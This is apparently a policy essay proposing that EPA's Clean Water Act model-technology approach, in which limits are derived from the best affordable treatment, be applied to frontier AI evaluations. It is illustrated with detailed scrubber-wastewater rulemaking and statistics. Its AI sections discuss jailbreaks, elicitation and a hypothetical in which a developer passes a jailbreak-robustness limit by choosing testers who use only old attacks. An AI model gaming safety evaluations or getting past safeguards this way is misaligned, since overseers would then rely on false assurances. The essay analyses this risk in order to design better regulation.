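# Performance standards or prescribed techniques for AI safety: applying the Clean Water Act's model-technology method to frontier model evaluations

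## Prescribed techniques, performance standards and management duties

A prescribed technique is a rule that dictates which method or equipment a regulated party uses, while a performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open. For example, a government that wants less arsenic in a river can prescribe a technique by ordering every factory upstream to install a particular filter. It can instead set a performance standard by ordering every factory to release no more than a stated amount of arsenic. Each factory can then choose its own filter or switch to a process that uses no arsenic.

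US law on industrial wastewater combines prescribed techniques with performance standards. Under the Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) picks a real treatment technology and sets a legal limit based on how well it performs, which each plant may meet by any means it likes. Governments now have to decide how to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, particularly how those companies test their models for danger. They could prescribe the tests and the protections, or simply require each company to have a plan. Another option, based on EPA's method, would be to find the best protection the industry can afford, measure what it achieves, and require every developer to do at least as well.

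### Three kinds of rule

Scholars of regulation had long framed the choice as one between prescribing techniques and setting performance standards. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, added management duties as a third option and sorted all three by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes. Every firm plans, acts and produces outputs, some of which harm other people. A prescribed technique applies to the firm's actions, and a performance standard applies to its outputs. A management duty applies to its planning and requires it to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

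Prescribed techniques are easy to follow and check. An inspector can see whether a required filter is installed, and a small firm need not pay a consultant to work out how to comply. But the same equipment will be excessive for some plants and too weak for others, and a firm has little reason to invent a cheaper method if the law already specifies one. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), a report on a 2002 workshop of regulators and researchers, also records the complaint that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf", because nobody may ever have checked how much protection the required equipment gives.

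Performance standards let each firm look for the cheapest way to achieve the result, and they still apply when technology changes. They are only as reliable as the measurement of that result. A continuous monitor can easily measure a smokestack's emissions, but regulators can't wait for reactor meltdowns and count them, so they have to accept predictions from simulations instead. One workshop participant feared "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own simulations favorably.

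The standard example of management duties is meat processing. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set its own limits for those points, and keep records that inspectors can read. This leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risk. But the regulator must judge what counts as good management, and a firm may write an excellent plan and not follow it.

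Coglianese and Lazer describe this last problem with a simple model. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's payoff from carrying out its plan, which it learns only after planning. Without penalties, the firm plans only if its expected payoff exceeds *C*. Once it has a plan, it carries the plan out if *M* is greater than −*P*, where *P* is the expected penalty for not doing so. *M* is often positive for a food company, because it loses customers if its food makes them ill, so requiring it to plan may be enough. *M* is negative for a precaution that costs the firm money and protects only strangers, so a duty to plan achieves nothing in that case unless someone enforces the plan.

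In their scheme, a performance standard is workable if the government can measure the harmful output at reasonable cost, and a prescribed technique is workable if the firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, a management duty fits best. The scheme rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature, asked colleagues and put out a call on an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives.

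### A limit that comes from a technique

EPA sets national wastewater limits, called effluent guidelines, industry by industry. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency gathers information on an industry's practices, discharges, treatment methods and finances, identifies the best technology the industry can afford, and bases the limits on what that technology achieves. EPA calls this the model technology, where "model" means example, and plants don't have to install it.

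Effluent guidelines set performance standards based on what a particular technique can achieve. The more familiar hybrid names a technology but adds an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it can show that the method works as well. Effluent guidelines let firms use any method that meets the standard without asking for an exemption.

The model-technology method also differs from most people's idea of a safety limit. The 2002 workshop distinguished standards based on an acceptable level of risk from standards based on what known technology can do. Effluent guidelines are the second kind. EPA develops them without regard to the effect on the particular river, which other parts of the Act cover. The agency can therefore set a numeric limit before anyone knows exactly how much harm a given dose of a pollutant does. But meeting that limit does not establish safety, since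 the river below a fully compliant plant can still be polluted.

The plant's freedom is also incomplete. EPA can enforce a numeric limit only where an approved test method exists for the pollutant, and the plant cannot devise its own. Where numeric limits are infeasible, the Act lets permit writers prescribe practices instead, such as maintenance procedures.

### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

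A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model can leave the class without changing, when newer models surpass it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) had earlier defined them as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Neither definition is much help to a company that needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it. Legislators have therefore tended to rely on the amount of computing used in training (the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations), which Schuett and colleagues describe as a proxy for capability, itself only a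 proxy for risk.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers might give a model a set of exercises in breaking into computers and count how many it completes. Testing is needed because training can produce dangerous abilities that no one intended. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full ability by rewording requests, supplying software tools or training the model further. If they put in too little effort, a capable model will get a low score.

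A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, and monitor logs for misuse. People who want dangerous output look for jailbreaks, inputs that get past these safeguards.

### Control, meter and limit

Existing classifications of rules do not divide up what a rule governs in quite the way that AI testing requires. Three things need separate names: the control, which reduces the harm; the meter, which measures it; and the limit, which is how much of it the law allows. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe a hybrid rule that includes all three. The US railroad regulator requires passenger cars to have a structure that absorbs energy in a crash (the control), and it sets how much of the impact the structure must absorb (the limit) in crash tests (the meter).

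| | Wastewater | Passenger rail cars | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Treatment equipment | Energy-absorbing structure | Refusal training, filters, monitoring |
| Meter | Approved laboratory method | Crash test | Evaluation |
| Limit | Amount of pollutant allowed | Impact the structure must absorb | For example, how many attacks may succeed |

EPA leaves the control free, and only the control. It writes the limit itself and prescribes the meter.

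An AI evaluation mostly measures a model. Running one doesn't make the model safer, just as testing water for arsenic doesn't remove the arsenic, although a developer who dislikes the result may change the model or decide not to release it. Letting developers choose their own safeguards follows EPA's approach, since they can use filters, refusal training or a new method as long as harmful output stays under the limit. Letting them choose their own tests, however, lets them decide how hard to look for harmful output. Suppose, hypothetically, that the law allows at most 10 successes in 1,000 attempts to get weapons advice out of a model. A tester who tries only old, published jailbreaks gets 4, so the model passes, but a skilled team writing new attacks gets 90 from the same model. The limit therefore doesn't restrain a developer who can choose the tester.

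### The case for leaving the tests open

In their chapter on frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues make a serious argument on the other side, that nobody yet knows how to write the test. They arrange requirements on a line from principles ("drive at a reasonable speed") to rules (a limit of 70 miles per hour), and ask how specific each requirement should be. The answer depends on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests match the public's.

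Their line from principles to detailed rules does not match the three kinds of rule. They note that "performance-based" and "management-based" regulation have both been used as names for the principle end, and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) also uses "principles-based" as a synonym for performance-based. (It proposes that governments set the outcomes and that developers buy oversight from private regulators, who must achieve them.) But a performance standard can sit anywhere on the line. One might require a railroad to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, and another might require it to keep them three feet from the rails. An arsenic limit is as exact as a speed limit but leaves open how to meet it. Advice to prefer principles is therefore advice against premature detail, and is not in itself a reason to avoid numeric limits on results.

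Schuett and colleagues want evaluation requirements to stay abstract for now, in both law and voluntary standards. They call evaluation "more art than science" and say that the best way to elicit a model's abilities varies from model to model and that the developer's staff know it best. They suggest that a rule might at most list the types of capability to test, involve independent third parties and require that results inform release decisions. For safeguards, they say standard-setting bodies could set objectives, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking, but should not dictate practices.

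That objective is a performance standard for the control, so it depends on measurement. "A certain level of robustness" can't be measured until somebody has fixed which attacks count, how skilled the attackers are and how long they get. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the limit is set after the test has matured. Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based over time. They base their caution on several assumptions, including that many safety practices are nascent and that regulators lack expertise. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, but are unsure whether this favors principles or rules, since a company may abuse a loose principle or game an exact rule. In the meantime, they want regulators and outside parties to watch closely.

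Coglianese, who helped devise the original classification, has since applied it to AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) reject fixed barriers as unrealistic for this technology and favour flexible management duties, though they add that these protect people only while humans maintain oversight. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), from the Society for Risk Analysis, whose journal published the article, gives the variety of AI as the reason. That variety is a good reason to avoid prescribed techniques across AI as a whole, but a weaker objection to a performance standard for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. The 2003 classification also makes performance standards depend on whether the government can measure the output, regardless of how much firms vary. If it can, a management duty gives up the advantages of a performance standard for no benefit;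 if it cannot, Coglianese and Crum are probably right.

Published work has compared AI with environmental law, but no published proposal appears to apply effluent guidelines, or the best-available-technology test behind many of them, to AI models. The fullest comparison is an essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, which draws on the US history of regulating chemicals and radiation to argue for separating the measurement of risk from the decision about how much to accept. The essay grants that the analogy is imperfect, since minor tweaks can change how safe a model is and curbs on models raise questions of free expression. It focuses on estimating harm from doses, a step that technology-based limits skip. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) lists the Clean Air Act's section on national air quality standards among its references, and those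 standards also start from health. The closest proposal in substance is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would have a federal regulator set binding minimum standards on a fixed cycle. "Proven feasibility" would inform the floor without capping it, and safety margins could not be lowered afterwards. This is close to EPA's reasoning, but ARI would apply the floor to the safety frameworks that developers write, including how they test and when they must respond. The proposal would therefore mainly raise the quality of a management duty, and it names bank supervision and the inspection of auditors as precedents for oversight.

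## How the EPA chooses a model technology

Many coal power plants use wet scrubbers to wash sulfur dioxide out of their smoke, which produces wastewater containing arsenic, mercury, selenium and nitrates. EPA has chosen a model technology for this wastewater three times, in 2015, 2020 and 2024, and made a different choice each time using the same procedure. EPA collects data on the industry, groups similar plants together, lists the treatment technologies that might work, weighs them against the factors in the Clean Water Act, and chooses a model technology.

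EPA does not consider the condition of the particular river when it sets a technology-based limit. EPA (2020) supported this practice by citing a 1972 statement by Senator Muskie, the Act's principal author. The limit is a minimum requirement, so under EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010), the official who writes a plant's permit must add a stricter limit if the river needs one.

Bromide, which is also found in scrubber wastewater, is an example. Before the 2020 rule, EPA staff visited two drinking-water plants in North Carolina that had changed their treatment because bromide from an upstream power plant was raising the level of disinfection byproducts. The agency still set no national bromide limit for most power plants and left the matter to individual permits.

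### Collecting data and dividing the industry

Section 308 of the Act lets EPA demand information from dischargers. In January 2018 EPA used this authority on nine power companies that it thought were testing new treatment systems, after it failed to get the test results voluntarily. It asked for test data, plans for new installations and the bids that contractors had submitted since 2013. It also visited seven plants and read 46 reports from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds.

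EPA could only request data from outside the United States, not require it. It knew of 12 foreign plants that cleaned scrubber wastewater with membranes, 10 of them in China. The vendor of the South Korean system declined to share performance data and said it had no interest in the American market. The vendor of the Finnish system did not supply any data either, and the pandemic prevented site visits. EPA later gave these gaps as one of its reasons for rejecting membranes.

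The agency then decides whether one limit can fit every plant. It may create a subcategory for plants that differ in a way the Act makes relevant, such as age, size or process, and courts have asked only for a "rough basis" for the division. In 2020 the EPA created three subcategories for scrubber wastewater, each with looser limits than those for the rest of the industry. They covered plants with very large flows (over four million gallons a day), generating units that ran at less than 10 percent of capacity, and units that would stop burning coal by the end of 2028.

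A subcategory can matter more than the main rule. Only one plant was known to qualify for the high-flow group, but when EPA proposed its next revision in 2023, it had seen filings seeking alternatives to the general limits for 90 generating units, 74 of them for the retirement group. The model technology for those 74 units was the settling pond, where solids sink but dissolved metals largely stay in the water. EPA's *Supplemental Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2024) abolished the other two groups for most purposes, kept the 2028 retirement group and added another for units that will stop burning coal by the end of 2034.

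### The levels of control

The Act sets several levels of control, which differ mainly in whose performance EPA takes as its benchmark.

| Level | Applies to | Benchmark | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practicable control technology (BPT) | Existing plants, all pollutants | Average of the best performers | EPA compares total cost with the pollution removed |
| Best conventional pollutant control technology (BCT) | Existing plants, conventional pollutants such as suspended solids | Conventional treatment of reasonable cost | Two-part test of cost-reasonableness |
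| Best available technology (BAT) | Existing plants, toxic and nonconventional pollutants | Best performance the industry can afford | EPA looks at the finances of the industry or subcategory |
| New-source standards | New plants, all pollutants | Best demonstrated technology | EPA considers cost, but the plant can design for the technology from the start |

Best practicable control technology (BPT) was the first standard and is the least strict. EPA bases it on the average performance of the best plants in an industry, so even this standard is higher than the average of all plants. If the whole industry performs badly, EPA may base the standard on a technology from another industry.

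EPA can base a BAT standard on a single plant. Courts have also let it rely on pilot studies, foreign plants and technology from unrelated industries. One appeals court, in a passage that EPA quotes, described the benchmark as "the pilot plant which acts as a beacon to show what is possible." EPA must also consider the age of equipment, the processes in use and any changes to them, and side effects other than water pollution, including energy use. The Act does not specify the weight of each factor, and courts have largely left that to the agency.

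The 2015 rule set different standards for new and existing plants. EPA had visited three Italian power plants that evaporated their scrubber wastewater, and it used their performance to set the standard for new American plants. Existing plants had to meet only limits based on biological treatment, although they could choose the evaporation-based limits in return for more time to comply.

EPA considers much the same factors when it sets the parallel standards for plants that discharge into a public sewer. Where no national guideline applies, the permit writer considers the BAT factors for the individual plant, using what the rules call "best professional judgment."

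### Three choices for scrubber wastewater

Before 2015, the national rules, last updated in 1982, limited only suspended solids and oil and grease in the industry's largest waste streams. Operators could meet those limits with settling ponds. By 2015, several better treatments existed. In chemical precipitation, operators add chemicals that turn dissolved metals into solid particles, then settle or filter out the particles. A bioreactor uses microbes to remove selenium and nitrates. Membrane filtration pushes water through pores fine enough to hold back dissolved salts, leaving a concentrated brine. Evaporators boil the water off or spray it as a mist into hot gas.

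EPA's model technology in 2015 was chemical precipitation followed by a bioreactor that held the water for roughly 10 to 16 hours. In 2020 EPA replaced the bioreactor with a smaller one that held the water for one to four hours, followed by an ultrafilter to catch fine particles. EPA agreed that the larger bioreactor was still available and affordable, and some commenters argued that the agency therefore had to keep it, because it removed more selenium. EPA answered that both systems removed over 99 percent of the selenium in untreated wastewater, that the smaller one needed fewer changes to the plant, and that it would save the industry about $52 million a year after tax. EPA thus read "best" to mean best after weighing all the factors, which allowed it to choose a slightly less effective treatment.

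The EPA rejected membranes in the same rule. No American power plant used them at full scale on scrubber wastewater, foreign data were limited, and plants would have to dispose of the brine, perhaps by mixing it with fly ash that they could otherwise sell. The agency did not dispute that evaporation was available, but rejected it because it cost 2.4 times as much as the chosen technology.

Four years later the agency reversed itself on nearly every point. In its 2024 rule, EPA chose membranes, thermal evaporators and spray evaporators, alone or in combination, as the model technology and set the limit at zero discharge. It counted 40 American coal plants with wet scrubbers that already discharged no scrubber wastewater. It also noted that the foreign membrane systems had kept working since 2020, that companies had run eight more pilot studies, and that a plant with a larger flow could install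 more membrane modules side by side. An updated model of the electricity market showed small economic effects across the industry. EPA now rejected the smaller bioreactor because it removed fewer pollutants than a technology the agency considered affordable.

New evidence explains part of this reversal, but less than the figure of 40 plants suggests. Many of those plants used evaporation ponds, recycled the water or mixed it with ash. Only seven ran the thermal or spray evaporators named in the rule, and there was still no full-scale American membrane system. The larger change was that the EPA accepted more uncertainty. In 2020 it treated missing data from foreign plants as a reason to wait, but in 2024 it treated years of continued operation at those plants as significant new information. Both positions fit the statute, which requires the EPA to identify the best available technology but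 does not specify how much proof of availability is needed.

### What the choice did to the numbers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Effluent limitations guidelines representing the degree of effluent reduction attainable* lists the limits for each model technology side by side because different groups of plants are subject to different limits. The table gives the highest concentration a plant may discharge on any one day, in micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram), nanograms (ng, billionths of a gram) or milligrams per liter.

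| Model technology | Arsenic (µg/L) | Mercury (ng/L) | Selenium (µg/L) | Nitrate/nitrite (mg/L) | Bromide (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical precipitation alone | 11 | 788 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Precipitation, short bioreactor and ultrafilter (2020) | 18 | 103 | 70 | 4 | No limit |
| Precipitation and membranes (voluntary program) | 5 | 23 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Membranes or evaporators, with reuse of the water (2024) | Zero discharge | Zero discharge | Zero discharge | Zero discharge | Zero discharge |

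Adding the bioreactor and ultrafilter cut the daily mercury limit by 87 percent, from 788 to 103 ng/L, but raised the daily arsenic limit from 11 to 18 µg/L. A plant that discharged 15 µg/L of arsenic one day would violate the limit for the simpler treatment but comply with the limit for the more advanced one.

The 30-day average limit for arsenic is 8 µg/L under both technologies, so the daily limits probably differ because EPA made different allowances for day-to-day variation. EPA explained a similar rise in the selenium limit between 2015 and 2020 this way, saying that the smaller bioreactor performed about as well over the long run but fluctuated more from day to day. Because EPA calculates the allowance statistically from plant data, a better treatment system can lead to a looser daily limit.

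The choice of technology also determines which pollutants are limited. Chemical precipitation removes metals, and the limits based on it cover only arsenic and mercury. Adding a bioreactor allows limits on selenium and nitrates, and membranes allow limits on bromide. The North Carolina drinking-water plants had a bromide problem in 2020, but that year's model technology did not address it.

### Zero discharge and the freedom to choose

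Each time EPA makes a performance standard stricter, fewer methods can meet it. Any system that keeps mercury below 103 ng/L also keeps it below 788 ng/L, but many systems that meet the 788 limit cannot meet the lower one.

A bioreactor cannot meet a zero-discharge limit, however well it works, because it releases treated water. A membrane system meets the limit only if the plant reuses the clean water that comes through the membrane. The other methods depend heavily on the site. Evaporation ponds need a warm, dry climate. A plant that recycles all its scrubber water builds up chlorides in its gypsum, which it then cannot sell for wallboard. Some plants can inject the wastewater underground or use it to wet down ash, and any plant can comply by no longer burning coal. A plant that keeps burning coal and cannot use these site-dependent methods is still legally free to choose any method, but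 only a few kinds of equipment would meet the limit, so the rule works much like a prescribed technique.

Plants still have some choice of technology. The 2024 rule also allowed no discharge of the water that plants use to carry away ash from the bottom of the furnace. One utility had told the EPA that it had no room for a particular dry conveyor, and the agency expected it to install a water-recycling system instead. The utility found another dry system that fit. If the rule had prescribed the conveyor, the utility would have needed an exemption.

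Companies that had just bought bioreactors to meet the 2020 limits objected that the 2024 rule would make them obsolete. EPA replied that a discharge permit lasts only five years, so no plant can count on its limits for longer than that, and that the deadline of December 31, 2029 gave them time. EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2025), a rule published on December 31, 2025, then moved the latest date for zero discharge of scrubber wastewater to December 31, 2034 and let permit writers extend it further at particular sites. It did not change the model technology. EPA cited supply-chain delays, the effect on electricity bills and rising demand for power, partly from data centers. "Energy requirements" are one of the factors the Act tells the agency to consider when it picks a technology, and here EPA used that factor to postpone the requirement. The 2020 limits apply to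 each plant until its new deadline.

### How courts have policed the choice

In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Train* (1977), the Supreme Court confirmed that these national limits are binding. Chemical companies had argued that EPA could only issue guidance for permit writers to apply plant by plant. The Court held that the agency may set uniform limits by regulation for whole categories of existing plants, as long as it makes some allowance for plants that differ from the rest. The Court required no such allowance for new plants.

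In *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980), the Supreme Court held that EPA need not grant a plant a variance from BPT limits just because it cannot afford to comply, since Congress had accepted that the limits would force some plants to close. EPA considers the costs of BPT for a category of plants, so one firm's weak finances do not lower the standard it must meet.

Both decisions favored EPA over industry. *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA* (2019), from the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, went against the agency for requiring too little. The 2015 rule had also covered leachate, the liquid that seeps through stored coal ash, and "legacy" wastewater, which plants had generated before the new limits took effect. For both, EPA had set BAT at the old BPT level, with settling ponds as the model technology. The court struck down both sets of limits. It found that EPA's own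 evidence did not support ponds as the best available technology for legacy wastewater. For leachate, it held that the agency had unlawfully merged BPT with BAT, which is supposed to be stricter, and had relied on reasons the Act does not authorize.

The court sent EPA back to justify a technology rather than naming a better one itself. In these cases, judges typically check that the agency has applied the right level of control and that its evidence supports its choice, but leave the weighing of factors to the agency. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on any of EPA's three technology choices for scrubber wastewater. Opponents challenged the 2015, 2020 and 2024 rules in three different appeals courts, but each time EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule and the court paused the dispute.

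The 2024 rule replaced the leachate limits that the Fifth Circuit had struck down. It required zero discharge for most leachate, and set arsenic and mercury limits based on chemical precipitation for "unmanaged" leachate, which escapes into groundwater before anyone collects it. EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), proposed on May 18, would revise the requirements for unmanaged leachate only. The agency estimates that this would save $446 million to $1.09 billion a year. It mainly argues that the 2024 analysis left out the cost of capturing and pumping the contaminated groundwater, and may not have fully accounted for closed plants that have no revenue to pay for treatment. EPA thinks that 63 to 111 plants may discharge unmanaged leachate, but found only seven that already pump and treat it.

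*EPN Comments on Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, describes the proposal as an exemption from the 2024 mercury and arsenic limits. If the omitted costs are as large as EPA now believes, the 2024 finding that the industry could afford the treatment was weak. But if a technology is unaffordable, EPA has reason to look for the next best one, and the Fifth Circuit's decision makes it risky to fall back on the weakest.

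The comment period closed on June 17, 2026, according to the tracker entry *EPA Proposed to Revise Power Plant Effluent Limitation Guidelines and Standards* (Harvard EELP, 2026). The proposal does not cover scrubber wastewater. In mid-July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still required zero discharge of that wastewater by the end of 2034. When EPA extended that deadline, however, it said it was also considering whether to change the technology on which the limit is based.

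## How the model technology becomes a numeric limit

EPA turns a technology into a limit by multiplying two numbers, which it estimates from the records of plants that already use the technology:

limit = long-term average × variability factor

The long-term average is the mean discharge that a well-run plant using the model technology achieves over time. Discharges vary from day to day, so the variability factor raises the limit above the average to allow for normal fluctuation. EPA usually sets a daily maximum for any single day and a lower monthly limit for the average of a month's samples. In EPA's *Statistical Support Document* (2015), which shows the working behind the 2015 scrubber-wastewater limits, the daily maximum is the estimated 99th percentile of daily discharges, the level that a plant performing like the model plants would stay under on 99 days in 100. The monthly limit is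 the 95th percentile of monthly averages. (A zero-discharge limit, such as the one in the 2024 rule, needs no such calculation.)

### The formulas

Twenty readings from a plant are too few to show the 99th percentile directly, so EPA fits a curve to the data and reads the percentile off the curve. It usually assumes that the data are lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the daily values follow a bell curve. Pollutant concentrations tend to fit this pattern because they can't fall below zero, are low on most days and occasionally spike. The pattern is also expected on physical grounds, because each stage of treatment removes a fraction of what reaches it. Random disturbances therefore multiply, so their logarithms add, and sums of many small random effects tend toward a bell curve.

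Suppose the logarithm of the daily value has mean μ and variance σ². The standard deviation σ measures how much the discharge fluctuates. The basic formulas appear in EPA's *Development Document for the Proposed Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2002), which covers meat and poultry plants:

long-term average = exp(μ + σ²/2)

99th percentile = exp(μ + 2.326σ)

daily variability factor = exp(2.326σ − σ²/2)

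The number 2.326 is the point on a standard bell curve with 99 percent of values below it. The factor is the 99th percentile divided by the average. If a plant averages 10 µg/L and σ is 0.6, the factor is 3.37 and the daily limit is about 33.7 µg/L. A steadier plant with the same average and a σ of 0.3 would have a limit of 19.2 µg/L.

Averages fluctuate less than single readings, because high and low days partly cancel out. There is no exact simple formula for the percentiles of an average of lognormal values, but a common approximation treats the average as lognormal too, with a smaller variance. For *n* independent samples a month:

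σₙ² = ln(1 + (exp(σ²) − 1)/n)

monthly variability factor = exp(1.645σₙ − σₙ²/2)

Here 1.645 marks the 95th percentile. With four samples a month, the example plant has a σₙ of 0.32, a monthly factor of 1.61 and a monthly limit of about 16.1 µg/L. In the 2002 document, EPA used a normal distribution for averages of 30 samples. With four samples, that method would give a limit of 15.4 µg/L. *Betting Against Stringency Mismatches in Standards and Limits* proposes an updated procedure for averages of lognormal data in which neighboring readings are correlated.

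The assumed number of samples affects the limit more than the choice of approximation does. With 30 samples a month instead of four, the same plant's monthly limit would be about 12.1. The 2015 limits assume weekly sampling. A plant that sampled only once a month would have about a 14 percent chance of exceeding the 16.1 limit on that single reading, even if it performed exactly like the model plant.

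### The selenium limit of 2015

EPA based its 2015 selenium limit on data from two Duke Energy plants in North Carolina, Allen and Belews Creek, which treated their scrubber wastewater with chemical precipitation and then a bioreactor. Most of the readings came from Duke's monitoring between 2008 and 2013. EPA added samples its staff took during a visit to each plant in 2010, and others it ordered the plants to take.

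| | Readings | Too low to measure reliably | Long-term average (µg/L) | Daily factor | Monthly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 182 | 100 | 7.134 | 3.283 | 1.589 |
| Belews Creek | 216 | 120 | 7.923 | 2.779 | 1.480 |
| Combined | 398 | 220 | 7.528 | 3.031 | 1.535 |

To combine plants, EPA takes the median of their long-term averages, which for two plants is also the mean, and the mean of their variability factors. It then multiplies the combined average by the daily and monthly factors. The daily limit is 7.528 × 3.031 = 22.8 µg/L, and the monthly limit is 7.528 × 1.535 = 11.6 µg/L, which EPA rounded up to 23 and 12. The 2020 daily limit of 70 µg/L is for the smaller bioreactor. Selenium in the untreated wastewater had averaged about 2,100 µg/L at Allen and 5,300 µg/L at Belews Creek.

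### Judgments about the data

EPA makes many decisions about the data before it fits any curve. For the 2015 rule, it excluded readings from unapproved or insensitive laboratory methods, from plant startups and shutdowns, and from periods when it judged that operators were not running the system properly. It listed every excluded reading with a reason. Some exclusions are uncontroversial, but the last kind gives the agency a lot of discretion, because removing high readings lowers both the average and the allowance for fluctuation.

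Start-up data can be hard to separate from normal operating data. The operators at Belews Creek reported that commissioning had ended on June 11, 2008, and EPA discarded the data up to then. Selenium was still unusually high in August and September. EPA suspected that commissioning might have continued into that period but couldn't confirm it, so it kept the readings, which made the limit somewhat looser.

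More than half of the selenium readings were too low to measure reliably. EPA handles these with a "modified delta-lognormal" model, adapted from one that Aitchison and Brown developed for economic data. The model treats a share δ of the readings as sitting at their detection limits and fits a lognormal curve to the rest. The long-term average then becomes

δ × (mean detection limit) + (1 − δ) × exp(μ + σ²/2)

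The percentile changes too. At Allen, δ was 0.55, so the 99th percentile of all readings was roughly the 97.8th percentile of the measurable ones, and 2.01 replaced 2.326.

EPA also tried replacing every reading below 5 µg/L with 5, because well-run laboratories generally can't measure selenium reliably below that level. This substitution is meant to keep a limit from being too strict for laboratories to verify. Here it instead lowered the daily limit to 22 µg/L, because it removed some of the fluctuation while raising the average only slightly. EPA calculated its limits both ways and used the higher result.

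The readings were also not independent, since high days tend to follow other high days. EPA estimated this autocorrelation at 0.69 for selenium and 0.89 for mercury, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for it hardly changed the selenium limits but raised the monthly mercury limit from 307 to 356 ng/L. The difference is probably due to how long the correlation lasts. If it shrinks by the same proportion each day, a correlation of 0.69 falls to 0.07 after a week, while one of 0.89 falls only to 0.44. In its 2002 meat and poultry proposal, EPA had too few data to estimate autocorrelation and assumed there was none.

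### A small number of plants

Selenium was a favorable case because Allen and Belews Creek performed almost equally well. For nitrate/nitrite, however, Belews Creek averaged 0.035 mg/L and Allen 2.5 mg/L, about 70 times as much. EPA combined their results into an average of 1.29 mg/L and multiplied it by a daily factor of 13.1. This gave a limit of 17 mg/L, nearly 500 times Belews Creek's average.

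Even Allen's figure of 2.5 depended heavily on the fitted curve. The plain average of its 30 readings was 1.17, and only 12 of them were high enough to measure reliably. One reading was recorded as 97 mg/L until Duke corrected it to 1. With so few measurable values, that correction must have changed the result substantially. The choice of how to treat low readings also mattered, since substitution would have produced a daily limit of 12.5.

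EPA based the limits for evaporation on a single plant, in Brindisi, Italy, where it took samples over three days in April 2011. The treated water contained no measurable arsenic or selenium, so EPA could not estimate how much their levels fluctuated. It set the daily limits at 4 µg/L for arsenic and 5 µg/L for selenium, the lowest levels it considered measurable, and set no monthly limits for either.

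For mercury, the three readings were 10.9, 20.4 and 20.7 ng/L. Their logarithms have a mean of 2.81 and a standard deviation of 0.37, which gives a long-term average of 17.8 ng/L, a daily factor of 2.19 and a limit of 39 ng/L, as EPA found. But three readings are too few to estimate fluctuation well. On the same lognormal assumption, a 95 percent confidence interval for the daily factor runs from about 1.5 to 15.

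EPA acknowledged this weakness in the 2002 document, warning that estimates based on as few as two distinct values "can be unstable". For an earlier rule on organic chemicals, the agency had required at least seven readings from a plant, three of them measurable, before estimating a factor. In 2015 it required three readings, two of them measurable.

EPA based the arsenic and mercury limits for biological treatment on data from Hatfield's Ferry, Keystone, Miami Fort and Pleasant Prairie, four plants that had chemical precipitation but no bioreactor. It did not use Allen and Belews Creek for these limits because neither plant added sulfide chemicals, which help remove dissolved mercury, and EPA considered that step part of the best available technology. The resulting daily mercury limit, 788 ng/L, was much looser than the performance of the technology it was supposed to represent. Water leaving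 the bioreactors at Allen and Belews Creek averaged 39 and 66 ng/L, and no reading at either plant exceeded 746.

EPA gave the four plants equal weight regardless of how much data each had, so Miami Fort's nine arsenic readings counted as much as the 130 from Hatfield's Ferry. Miami Fort's readings were nearly identical to one another, which lowered the average variability factor and made the limit stricter.

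### What the percentile means

Every reading above the limit is a violation, even though the limit is set at the 99th percentile. EPA calls it "incorrect" to read the percentile as permission to exceed the limit on one day in a hundred. It expects a plant to design and run its treatment system to achieve the long-term average rather than the limit, and to use the gap between the two only to absorb fluctuation.

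The model plants did not always meet the limits. Six of the 398 selenium readings were above the daily maximum, which is close to the statistically expected rate. For arsenic, 28 of the 130 readings at Hatfield's Ferry exceeded the daily maximum of 11 µg/L, and 15 of its 27 monthly averages exceeded the monthly limit of 8. Hatfield's Ferry averaged 9.1 µg/L, while the median for the four plants was 6.0. Because EPA uses the median, a plant can supply data for a limit and still fall well short of meeting it.

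EPA checks for this in an engineering review, comparing the proposed limits with the data behind them and examining why any readings were too high. It concluded that the plants could comply if they tried. Hatfield's Ferry had no arsenic limit in its permit, and its operators were controlling acidity and suspended solids instead. The two bioreactor plants had no permit limits for selenium either. EPA also cited another power plant, Mountaineer, which had cut its mercury by about another 80 percent, mainly by changing the chemicals it added. EPA's cost estimate for the rule included better monitoring, extra staff and more careful dosing.

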